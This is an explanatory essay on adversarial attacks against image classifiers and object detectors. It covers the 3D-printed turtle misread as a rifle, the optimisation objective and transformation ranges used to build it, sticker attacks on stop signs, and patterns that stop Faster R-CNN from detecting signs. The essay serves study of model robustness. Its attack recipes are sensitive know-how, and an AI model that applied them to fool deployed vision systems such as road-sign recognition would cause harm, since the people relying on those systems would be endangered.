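The students measured d in the LAB colour space. Computers usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, but equal steps in those amounts do not look equally large to people. LAB describes a colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. It is designed so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches the difference people perceive. For example, starting from a mid-grey with all three colour values at 0.5, raising green by 0.1 moves the colour about 19 units in LAB, while raising blue by 0.1 moves it about 15. A program that measures distance in LAB will therefore make the blue change if both help the attack equally.

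A strict limit on the average distance would be awkward to enforce. In the ordinary attack, every colour value has its own limit, so the program can clip the values one by one. Here a single limit covers all texture points and all views together, and the program would have to search for the nearest texture that satisfies it after every step. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by turning the limit into a penalty, as Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had done for ordinary adversarial images. With the penalty, the October version of the full objective is:

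maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖² ]

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, here squared. The attacker chooses the number λ, which sets how much the log-probability must rise to justify an increase in visible change. The program can estimate the penalty from the same sampled views as the log-probability, so the penalty adds almost no computation. At the first step the altered texture is identical to the original, so the penalty has no effect. Its influence grows as the texture moves away from the original, until the added penalty would cancel any further gain in log-probability.

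A penalty does not guarantee any particular limit on the change. Some views may look more altered than others, and a texture point may change a great deal if that helps the attack enough. The attacker also has to find a suitable λ by trial. For each simulated object and target class, the students tried four values fixed in advance.

They write that, from these values, they chose the smallest λ that kept "adversariality", the share of views that the classifier assigns to the target class, near 90%. This is puzzling because a larger λ penalises visible change more heavily, so the largest λ that reaches 90% should leave the texture closest to the original, and the smallest would normally alter it most. The rule would make sense if λ multiplied the log-probability instead of the distance, so the sentence may be a slip. If the students followed the rule as written, they altered those textures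 more than they had to.

### The optimisation loop

At each step, the program estimated the average from a batch of 40 views. A step runs as follows:

1. Draw random poses, camera distances and backgrounds, and obtain M and b for each from the renderer.
2. Multiply the current texture by each M, add b, and apply any random changes in light and colour, to get 40 pictures.
3. Pass the pictures through Inception v3 and compute the log-probability of the target class, the penalty and the gradient for every pixel.
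4. Map each picture's gradient back to the texture through its M, and average the 40 results.
5. Move the texture a small distance along the average, and clip any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
6. Keep up to 80% of the views for the next batch, replace at least eight with new ones, and repeat.

Reusing views saves work because M and b depend on the pose and not on the texture. When the texture changes, the program only has to redo the multiplication. If each step uses 40 views, keeping 32 from the previous step and replacing eight at random, a view stays in use for five steps on average. A run of 1,000 steps would then need 8,032 renderings instead of 40,000.

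The disadvantage is that consecutive batches overlap. If one batch contains too many views of the belly, the next probably will too, so errors take longer to cancel than they would with 40 new views every time. But the program still receives at least eight new views at every step, which keeps it from relying on one fixed set of poses, as it had on five fixed zooms in one of the July tests.

The batch was also four times as large as in Athalye's worked example of the rotated cat, which averaged over 10 rotations. If the views varied equally in both cases, this would halve the typical error of the estimate. But views of a solid object vary much more than small rotations of a picture do, so the turtle probably needed the larger batch.

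### The range of simulated views

Athalye and colleagues used one distribution T for flat pictures, another for objects they tested only in simulation, and a third for the two objects they printed. In the table, colour values run from 0 to 1, and distances and shifts are in the units of the simulated scene. Within each range, every value was equally likely.

| | Flat pictures | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
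|---|---|---|---|
| Size or camera distance | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | distance 2.5 to 3.0 | distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | any within the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background colour | – | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1, 1) |
| Brightness, amount added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, factor | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
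| Each colour channel, amount added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, factor | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

Rotation varied the most, since the object could take any orientation, including upside down, whereas Sharif and colleagues had rotated their glasses by at most four degrees. Brightness also varied widely. Every colour value in a view was multiplied by the same number, which was four times as large for the brightest views as for the darkest.

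The range of distances is much narrower. At a distance of 2.5 the object looks only about 20% larger than at 3.0, while the cat that Athalye and Sutskever made in July had to work at every zoom from 1x to 5x. The turtle's texture was therefore much stronger evidence against doubts about viewing angle than against doubts about distance, which had been the Illinois team's main argument. An attacker could widen the distance range in the same program, but the students did not do so for the printed objects.

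The ICML paper explains that a larger set of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, because fewer small changes work under all of them. A picture needs a smaller perturbation to keep fooling the classifier under rotation alone than under rotation, shifting and rescaling together. For the same reason, solid objects generally need larger changes to their textures than flat pictures do. No perturbation would work if a transformation replaced every pixel with a random value, because none of the altered texture would reach the classifier.

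The students picked the target classes at random and got "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. This made the test harder than choosing labels to which the classifier already gave fairly high scores for these shapes.

### Colour errors in printing

The finished texture is a file of exact colours that the printer has to reproduce on a solid surface. The students used commercially available full-colour 3D printing, with money and technical help from John Carrington and the company ZVerse. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors, which varied from one print to the next. They show a 3D-printed model whose colours are clearly off when compared with the digital texture and a page from an ordinary laser printer.

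The same problem had weakened the most finely adjusted attacks in the printed-page experiment. Sharif and colleagues had dealt with it by penalising colours that their inkjet printer could not produce. That method requires measuring how the printer reproduces each colour, and it works only if the printer makes the same errors every time, which the turtle's printer did not.

The students therefore included printing errors among the random transformations. For every simulated view, the program multiplied the red, green and blue values by separate random factors between 0.7 and 1.3 and added a separate random amount to each. For example, a neutral grey of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) could become a brownish orange of (0.65, 0.5, 0.35). The error in a particular print was not known in advance, so the program had to find a texture that worked on average over all the possible errors.

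A change of this kind is another multiplication and addition, so the picture is still a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant, and the gradient is as easy to compute as before. If the same three factors apply to the whole picture, a patch that is redder than its neighbour stays redder, unless both reach the limit of the colour range. A pattern made of such contrasts can therefore survive a colour cast that would probably ruin one that depends on an exact shade.

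The program also changed the brightness of all three channels together. Combined, the two factors could turn a colour value of 0.4 into anything from 0.14 to 1.04, and the upper end of that range is brighter than a picture can show. Few real prints or photographs are that far off, so some of the computation went to conditions that would hardly ever occur.

Allowing for a wider range of colour errors requires a larger perturbation, which is more visible. Athalye and colleagues predicted that a more accurate printing process would have allowed a smaller one. In the ICML paper they added that a more detailed model of the printer would also have helped, especially one that included its gamut, the set of colours it can produce. When a printer cannot produce a colour, it substitutes a similar one, so two different colours in the file can come out the same. Three random factors applied to the whole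 picture do not reproduce that kind of error.

### What the simple renderer left out

Athalye and colleagues describe their simulation of rendering and photography as a "crude, high-variance approximation". It handled geometry properly, including perspective and which parts of the surface are hidden, but treated light much more simply. It included an overall change in brightness and a colour error, but no shadow across half of the shell or glossy highlight that moves as the camera moves. Every background was a single flat colour, whereas real photographs show tables, grass and other objects. The simulation also left out blur from poor focus or a moving camera.

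The formula Mx + b could include some of these omitted effects. In a fixed pose under a fixed lamp, shading multiplies each pixel by a factor that does not depend on the texture, so a programmer could include it in M. A white highlight or a photograph of a garden could go into b. Some effects do not fit, such as light that bounces off one coloured part of the object onto another, because the two colours multiply each other. To include those, an attacker would need a more elaborate differentiable renderer. Athalye and colleagues point out that EOT works with any differentiable simulation.

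The students relied instead on wide ranges to cover what they had left out. The program never simulated a shadow, but it darkened whole pictures by half, and a texture that withstands this may also withstand a shadow on one side. They illustrate this with three photographs of the turtle in very different surroundings, all of which Inception v3 labelled "rifle". However, the method gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen distribution, and nobody could tell from the ranges alone how often a printed object would fool the classifier. The students suggest that, for specialised uses, an expert could model the real conditions more precisely.

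## What the viewpoint tests measured

Athalye and colleagues measured how often their attack worked against the Inception v3 classifier on 1,000 flat images, 200 simulated objects, and the printed turtle and baseball. They chose every target class at random.

As a formula, adversariality (the share of views that get the target label) is:

adversariality = E_{t∼T} [ C(t(x′), y_target) ]

C equals 1 if the target class is the classifier's most probable label for a view, and 0 otherwise. Confidence does not affect the score, so a view in which "rifle" is only slightly more probable than the next label counts the same as one in which it has a probability of 99%. The students estimated the average of C from many views, and measured accuracy the same way.

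| Test | Views of each item | Target class | Another wrong label | Correct label | Correct label without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures | 1,000 simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| 200 simulated objects | 100 simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% | 100% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% | 100% |

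The target-class column shows how often the classifier gave the label the attacker chose. If the attacker only wants the classifier to misidentify the object, every wrong label counts as a success, and the rates rise to 98% for the printed turtle and 90% for the printed baseball. The increase is larger for the baseball because almost a third of its photographs got a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

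### Flat pictures and simulated objects

For the flat test, the students altered the first 1,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which the classifier had not trained on. They then tested each altered picture under 1,000 new random distortions, for a million views in total. According to the October version of the paper, the classifier assigned even the least successful picture to its target class in 80.1% of its views.

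The method sometimes failed on simulated objects. The students used ten shapes (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi) and drew 20 target classes for each. The average adversariality was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. No object can score above 100%, which is less than one standard deviation above the average, so most of the spread must come from objects that scored far below average. For the average to be this low, at least 15 of the 200 objects must have scored below 90%, the level the students were aiming for. In the October test of 100 objects, the worst one was not classified as its target in any of its 100 views.

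The sample pictures in the October version suggest that the target class matters as well as the shape. With "jigsaw puzzle" as the target, the classifier gave that label a probability of at least 83% in all four views of the turtle. With "Bouvier des Flandres", a dog breed, as the target for the same turtle, the four probabilities were 1%, 6%, 21% and 84%. For a baseball with "Airedale terrier" as the target, the probabilities were 94%, 6%, 96% and 18%.

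The attack's average success rate hardly changed between October and July, from 84.0% to 83.4%, although the students added five shapes. The classifier's accuracy on the unaltered objects fell from 84.0% to 68.8%. If the first five shapes kept their averages, the classifier recognised the five new ones in only about 54% of views, and the attack succeeded on them about 83% of the time. The attack therefore seems to have worked about as well on shapes that the classifier often misclassified without it.

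All these simulated views came from the same ranges that the students had used to compute the textures. The test shows that a texture also works in poses the program had not used, but only the photographs tested it under conditions that the simulation left out.

The paper also reports how much the attack changed each picture, but readers cannot judge from these figures how visible the changes were, because the figures cannot all be on the same scale. Athalye and colleagues said in October that they had measured the distance in red, green and blue values, and in July that they had used LAB. The average for flat pictures is nevertheless 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ in both versions, while the average for simulated objects rose about ninetyfold, from 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.9 × 10⁻³. The individual flat pictures shown in October have distances of 0.2 to 0.3, thousands of times the reported average. Athalye and colleagues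 write that many of their examples look the same as the originals and that others have noticeable changes. They report no test in which people tried to recognise the objects.

### A hundred photographs of each print

The students took 100 photographs each of the turtle and the baseball, walking around each object and moving it up and down, and ran the classifier on every photograph. For the turtle, they counted any of ImageNet's five turtle categories as correct. This is a fair way to score the classifier, since a person would not count confusing one turtle species with another as a mistake.

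The turtle's results are very close to the average for simulated objects, with 82% against 83.4% for the target class and 2% against 1.1% for the correct label. Printing errors, real light and a real camera therefore did not ruin the attack. They may have weakened it, but we can't tell by how much because "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" does not give simulated success rates for the two printed textures. The turtle's texture might have scored 82% in simulation too, or it might have scored 98% and lost 16 points when the turtle was printed and photographed.

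A sample of 100 also leaves some statistical uncertainty. If the photographs had been a random sample of all possible views, a Wilson interval would give the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of photographs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the turtle, p = 0.82 and n = 100, which gives an interval centered at 80.8% with a margin of 7.5 points either way, or about 73% to 88%. The baseball's interval runs from about 49% to 68%.

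But the photographs were not a random sample. In a footnote, Athalye and colleagues say they avoid calling the viewpoints "random" because they neither generated them with a program nor drew them from a defined distribution. Someone who walks round an object may take more pictures from comfortable angles than from awkward ones, which would shift the success rate if the attack works better or worse from those angles. Neighbouring photographs also show much the same part of the surface, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent views. If they carried only as much information as 25 independent views, the turtle's interval would widen to between 63% and 92%, and the baseball's to between 40% and 76%. The classifier would still label the turtle a rifle from most viewpoints, but it might not label the baseball an espresso from most of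 them.

The students report results for only one print of each object, though they had found that colour errors varied between prints, so a second turtle made from the same file might have scored differently. They also do not say how far the camera was from the objects, so the 82% figure does not resolve the Illinois team's doubts about distance.

They also attacked a classifier whose internals they knew, and the paper reports no test on any other model. Athalye told *Fortune* that similar software from Microsoft and the University of Oxford had "also stumbled" (Vanian, 2017, *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*). He gave no figures, and "stumbled" could mean that those models classified the turtle as a rifle or only that they did not classify it as a turtle. Later researchers properly measured whether such attacks transfer to other models.

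### Why the baseball did worse

The turtle was classified as its target 23 percentage points more often than the baseball, and Athalye and colleagues do not explain why. The intervals for 100 random photographs do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even if the photographs amount to somewhat fewer than 100 independent views.

Perhaps a baseball is unusually easy to recognise. It looks much the same from every side, and Inception v3 gave the label "baseball" a probability of 100% in all eight sample renderings of the unaltered ball in the October version. An attack on the ball therefore has to overcome strong evidence for the correct label in every view. The turtle was slightly easier to misread, and its correct label had a probability of only 20% in one sample rendering.

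The target may also have mattered, since "espresso" could be a difficult label to produce on a white ball, just as "Bouvier des Flandres" was difficult on a turtle. Or the baseball may have been printed with worse colours. The two objects differ in shape, target class and print, so it is impossible to tell from the photographs which of these differences mattered. The simulated test could have helped separate the effects of shape and target, because it combined each shape with 20 targets, but the paper gives only the average over all ten shapes.

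### Unaltered objects and unusual poses

An attack's success rate means little without knowing how the classifier handles the unaltered object, so the students also printed an ordinary turtle and baseball. They report that Inception v3 labelled these correctly in 100% of "a large number of samples", though a caption in the 2018 version gives the turtle's figure as "nearly 100%". Nearly all the errors on the altered prints must therefore come from the new colours.

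The simulated control was much weaker, with Inception v3 recognising the unaltered objects in only 68.8% of views. The choice of objects probably explains much of the difference. The classifier recognises both of the printed shapes well, but the simulated set also included a dog that it hardly recognised in any of the sample views. The way the students held the camera may also have contributed, since the simulated objects appeared in uniformly random orientations and people seldom photograph things that way.

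In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) studied how Inception v3 classifies ordinary objects in unusual poses. They bought 3D models of 30 objects that might appear in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a park bench, and did not change their textures. From 36 common viewpoints per object, the classifier was right 83% of the time, slightly better than on ImageNet photographs. They then rendered each object three million times at random positions, distances and angles, under three kinds of lighting. The classifier was right in 3.09% of these views for the median object, with results ranging from 0.29% for a jeep to almost 50% for an umbrella.

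Small movements were often enough to cause a mistake. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier had recognised, changed one setting at a time, and recorded the smallest change that produced a wrong label. This was typically a rotation of about 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis, or a 5.4% change in the area the object took up in the picture. They suspect that ImageNet is part of the cause, because people photograph buses from the front or the side and almost never upside down. When they searched the training photographs of three categories for pictures resembling the misread poses, they found none.

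The 3.09% is far below the 68.8% that Athalye and colleagues measured on the same network, but the two tests differed a great deal. Alcorn's objects could be tiny in the distance or so close that they overflowed the picture, while the turtle's simulated camera barely changed its distance. Many of the traffic objects also look completely different from above or below, unlike an orange. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on five balls and found error rates of 4%, 4% and 5% for three soccer balls, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball. Many of the wrong labels for the volleyball and ping-pong ball were reasonable, such as "golf ball". These results support the idea that a ball is hard to attack, although the search did not include a baseball.

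Their results weaken any argument that rests only on how often a classifier gets an object wrong. If a classifier misreads an altered, printed jeep from most angles, it might misread an unaltered one just as often. Targeted success is much better evidence, because ordinary mistakes are spread across many labels. Alcorn's 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels between them, and the classifier gave the median object 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence. Ordinary mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain an altered turtle that keeps getting the one label its makers picked at random beforehand. In the students' own simulated control, the classifier gave unaltered objects the target label in 0.01% of views, or about two in 20,000.

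The same distinction appears when Alcorn and colleagues test other networks on poses that Inception v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. For the median object, AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of these poses, and the newer ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But only 10% of AlexNet's wrong labels and 28% of ResNet-50's matched Inception's. If the Microsoft and Oxford models "stumbled" on the turtle by giving it some other wrong label, that would show much less than if they had labelled it a rifle.

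### Revolvers, holsters and coffee

When the attack missed its target label, the classifier usually failed to identify the object correctly too. It gave another wrong label to 16 of the 18 turtle photographs that it did not classify as "rifle", and to 31 of the 41 baseball photographs that missed their target.

Many of these labels were close to the target. Athalye and colleagues report that the turtle's most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery", though they give no counts for either object. A system that raises an alarm for any firearm would also respond to "revolver", so the 82% may understate how often the turtle would set it off.

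The near misses also suggest that the texture contained something the classifier associates with guns in general, and did not just raise one output. Two of the turtle's makers, Ilyas and Engstrom, later worked on a theory that would explain this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that do help predict the label, although people do not notice them.

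They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, for example a measure of how furry it looks. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ:

E [ min_{δ∈Δ} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

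A non-robust feature predicts the label well in ordinary photographs, but a small deliberate change to the image can make it indicate the wrong label. Because training rewards only accuracy, a classifier uses such features as readily as it uses ears and tails.

To test whether these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures whose labels all looked wrong:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another category for it, say "cat".
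2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier label the picture "cat".
3. File the altered picture under "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new classifier on the result.
5. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
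| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new category fixed for each old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten categories, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The new classifiers did far better, although a person could see no connection between the training pictures and their labels. The most striking result is in the last row. If every dog is labeled "cat", the classifier learns from the visible features to call dogs cats, so it should do badly on ordinary photographs. It still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

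Ilyas and colleagues cite two findings that limit what this proves. Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, so non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation.

Applied to the turtle, the theory would mean that its shell carries patterns that tend to accompany rifles in ImageNet photographs. Revolvers and holsters probably share some of those patterns, which would explain the near misses. The patterns may survive 3D printing and changes in lighting or camera angle even though they are "non-robust", because that term means only that an attacker can easily reverse them with a deliberate change from the set Δ. Applying the theory to the turtle is an extrapolation, because the experiment used small perturbations to flat pictures,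 while EOT needs larger changes that may include coarser and more visible patterns.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation of adversarial examples is generally accepted, and they propose superposition as another. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. These side effects stay small in ordinary pictures, but an attacker can combine many of them to activate an unwanted feature strongly.

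Gorton and Lewis trained tiny networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. The networks generally became easier to attack as superposition increased, and training them to resist attacks reduced it. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it, so the evidence there covers only how training against attacks affects superposition, not how superposition affects robustness. They believe their account also explains the experiment with wrong labels, because a perturbation that works through overlapping features still contains useful information about them.

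The revolver and holster labels are consistent with both theories. Anything that raises the score for "rifle" will probably also raise the scores for similar categories, because the classifier has learned to use much of the same evidence for all of them.

### From 82% to "every viewpoint"

The public heard a stronger claim than the photographs support. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, repeated the "every viewpoint" claim from LabSix's announcement in its press release *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, which said the network misreads both objects "no matter what angle" it views them from. Vice's *'We Should Be Worried' This Computer Thought a Turtle Was a Gun* described the turtle as adversarial "at any angle", and Digital Trends' *That turtle is a gun!* used the phrase "regardless of the angle". Quartz's *There's a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world* gave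 the only number, reporting "nearly 100% accuracy" for the method on printed models including the turtle and the baseball, which is about 40 percentage points too high for the baseball.

The journalists' wording was already in the paper. In October, Athalye and colleagues wrote that they could produce objects "adversarial from every viewpoint", a few pages before the table with 82% and 59%. They removed that sentence from the 2018 text but kept "at every viewpoint" in the caption of the first picture. Their best support for the phrase is a video of the turtle. They ran every frame through the classifier and report that it consistently output "rifle". But a video follows only one path around the object, and 18 of the 100 photographs were not classified as "rifle".

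Some coverage also understated how visible the changes were. Vanian reported, citing Athalye, that the human eye could not recognise any of the changes to the turtle image, but the paper acknowledges that some of its examples have noticeable changes.

The claim about real systems also changed between versions. The October abstract ends by calling adversarial examples "a practical concern for real-world systems", and the *Independent* put "practical concern" in its subheading (Sulleyman (2017), in *'Vulnerable' AI tricked into thinking a turtle is a rifle*). The 2018 abstract claims only that such examples exist. That version's introduction still describes the work as "demonstrating conclusively" that they are a practical concern, but its conclusion says only that the results "suggest" this.

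One turtle that gets the chosen label from most sides is enough to prove that an adversarial object exists, despite any doubts about sampling or the number of prints. A single failed photograph is enough to refute the claim that the object works from every viewpoint. Whether such objects are a practical concern depends on facts that the students did not measure, such as whether an attacker could make one without access to the model's internals and whether systems in use work like Inception v3.

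MIT CSAIL's release cautioned that nobody had evidence of such attacks happening, but it also suggested that the method could make an object "entirely invisible" to a network. The experiment could not have tested that, because only a detector can fail to find an object, and the students had not attacked a detector.

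## October 2017 to 2018: from classifiers to detectors, patches and road signs

The students who made the turtle wanted to refute the Illinois team. MIT CSAIL's *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, a later profile of the group, quotes Ilyas on the July 2017 claim that a moving camera defeats an attack: "We thought, there's no way that's true!" But the Illinois team had tested a detector, while the turtle fooled a classifier, so a sceptic could accept the turtle result and still doubt that a doctored road sign would fool a car. From October 2017 the two sides argued mainly about detectors and stop signs.

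### Stickers on real road signs

Another group, from Michigan, Washington, Berkeley and elsewhere, had been attacking road signs since July. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered full-size signs with posters and stickers. In simplified notation, their method solves this problem:

minimise λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_{x∼X} [ J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y_target) ]

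Here δ is the perturbation and M is a mask, equal to 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The first term penalises large changes. NPS penalises colours a printer cannot produce, and had already been used by Sharif and colleagues. The last term is an average over photographs x of the sign, as in EOT. J is high when the classifier f gives the target class a low probability, and T shifts and turns the stickers to match the sign's pose in each photograph.

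Eykholt and colleagues' method differs from the turtle's mainly in its use of photographs. They took these at various distances and angles and in varying light, then used software to add random crops, brightness changes and distortions. They argued that purely simulated views, like those used for the turtle, can miss subtle physical effects.

To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first let the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favours a few large changes over many small ones. They then placed the mask over the regions where the program had concentrated its changes, shaped it to look like graffiti or abstract art, and ran the computation again.

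They tested the signs on two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs in place of the German ones, was 95.7% accurate. They photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph, then classified every tenth frame.

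| Altered sign | Classifier | Target class | Success, fixed positions | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
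| Right-turn sign, altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |

LISA-CNN labelled the unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame of its drive-by test. The attack method also worked on Inception v3, the classifier the turtle had fooled. With a single sticker on each object, Inception v3 classified a microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

The graffiti stickers failed at five of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet, and succeeded at every position from 15 to 40 feet, so distance did not weaken them in the way the Illinois team had predicted. The test of angle was narrower, because the camera moved more than 15 degrees off centre only at 5 and 10 feet.

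### October 2017: the same signs in front of two detectors

In October, Lu and colleagues ran the published photographs and videos of these signs through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image that may contain an object, then labels each region and refines its box. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones, although YOLO lost small, distant signs sooner than Faster R-CNN did. Lu and colleagues give no counts, writing that the effects are too strong for significance testing to be worthwhile.

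Lu and colleagues offered several explanations, the most important of which was cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cut the sign out of each picture before classification, and the classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels. If the crop fits the sign closely, a sign looks nearly the same to the classifier from 40 feet away as from 15. Lu and colleagues therefore thought the experiment could not show whether a pattern survives changes of scale and angle. The low resolution may also have helped the attacker, because fewer pixels needed changing.

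A detector has to find its own box and seldom places it exactly. Researchers score a box by dividing the area where it overlaps the true box by the total area the two boxes cover, and they commonly accept a score of 0.5 or higher as correct. A box of the right size and shape that is a third of a sign's width too far to one side scores 0.5, because the overlap is two-thirds of the sign's box and the total area is four-thirds. An adversarial pattern therefore has to work at many positions within the box. Detectors can also use a sign's surroundings, which the crop had removed.

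Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged in the 2018 version of their paper that they had cropped every image by hand. When they retested the abstract stickers with partly random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the success rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

The detector test was also limited. Eykholt and colleagues had computed their signs for two small classifiers, without using YOLO or Faster R-CNN, so Lu and colleagues were testing whether the attack transferred to detectors. Its failure is weak evidence about whether an attack computed for a detector would work.

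Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for doubt. Adversarial images must be rare among natural ones, because classifiers are accurate on ordinary photographs. A pattern that works from every angle and distance would need a connected family of these rare images, one for each view. They asked why a network's errors should line up with the movements of a camera, and thought it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed those movements. The turtle, posted later that month, was strong evidence against their view for changes of angle. The students' program searched for a texture that produced such a family, so they did not have to explain why such families exist.

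Lu and colleagues wrote of patterns that could fool a detector in the physical world: "There is currently no evidence that such patterns exist." They did not claim that detectors are immune. Their only overstatement was that every attack they knew of targeted a classifier. Xie, Wang and colleagues had fooled the detector Faster R-CNN in March 2017, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, though only with altered image files.

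### December 2017: the sceptics fool a detector

Two months later, three of the four Illinois researchers produced the evidence themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, attacked Faster R-CNN with a method much like the turtle's. They filmed 22 videos while approaching stop signs and took five frames from each. In every frame they marked the sign's eight corners by hand, so that a program could paste an altered sign over the real one at the right size, slant and brightness. The program then minimised an average over the frames:

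Φ(T) = (1/N) · Σ_i max_b φ(b)

T is the sign's texture, N is the number of frames, and φ(b) is the stop-sign score of box b. One confident box is enough for a detection, so the attacker has to lower the maximum score in each frame. The program changed each colour value by the smallest possible amount at each step and needed hundreds or thousands of steps.

Lu and colleagues used 12 videos to compute the pattern, five to decide when to stop the computation and five as a test. In the test videos, Faster R-CNN detected the first altered sign in none of the 25 frames and the second in one. For these tests, they had added the pattern to the frames with software. They then printed three patterns, stuck them to a real 30-inch stop sign and drove past with a camera.

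| Pattern | Detected in altered files | Detected when printed | Real sign nearby detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no penalty on visible change | 1 of 110 (1%) | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2: with a penalty | 10 of 110 (9%) | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3: with a penalty, many more steps | 1 of 40 (3%) | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Patterns 1 and 2 hardly worked once printed. The detector found them about as often as the real sign, though this comparison slightly understates the attack's effect because the real sign was smaller, at 20 inches, and so harder to detect. Only pattern 3 clearly worked, and Lu and colleagues describe it as much more extreme than the others.

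Even pattern 3's success depended on the sign's surroundings. Against trees, Faster R-CNN found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the real sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames, and at close range in 48 of 51. Lu and colleagues suggest that poor contrast with the trees may have helped the attack. ShapeShifter, a paper on a later attack, states more bluntly that even a person would have had difficulty seeing the sign.

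The gap between files and prints may be partly due to what the program simulated. It used real views of a sign but adjusted only geometry and average brightness, leaving out printing errors. The turtle's makers had varied every colour at random to account for such errors. Lu and colleagues thought better modelling of the viewing conditions might narrow the gap.

They report that the altered files also fooled YOLO about half the time. Their counts support this only for signs in front of trees, where YOLO missed 57 of 104. Against the sky, it missed 18 of 156. They give no YOLO results for unaltered signs, so YOLO may have missed some of these signs even without the alterations.

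Tests on faces showed why large changes were necessary. With a small perturbation, a face detector based on Faster R-CNN missed the face in all 60 frames used to compute the attack but found it in 16 of 20 test frames. With a large perturbation, it missed the face in all 60 and found it in only one of the 20. A small perturbation could exploit details of particular frames, but a perturbation had to be obvious to work on new views. The simple defences of blurring and smoothing the images restored detection of all ten stop signs altered for a single image, but had little effect on the patterns computed over many views.

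In their introduction, Lu and colleagues accepted the turtle result with reservations, describing the turtle as an object with visible patterns that classifiers get wrong from different angles "at a roughly fixed distance". Both reservations are fair, because some of the students' objects had noticeable changes and their simulation covered a narrow range of distances.

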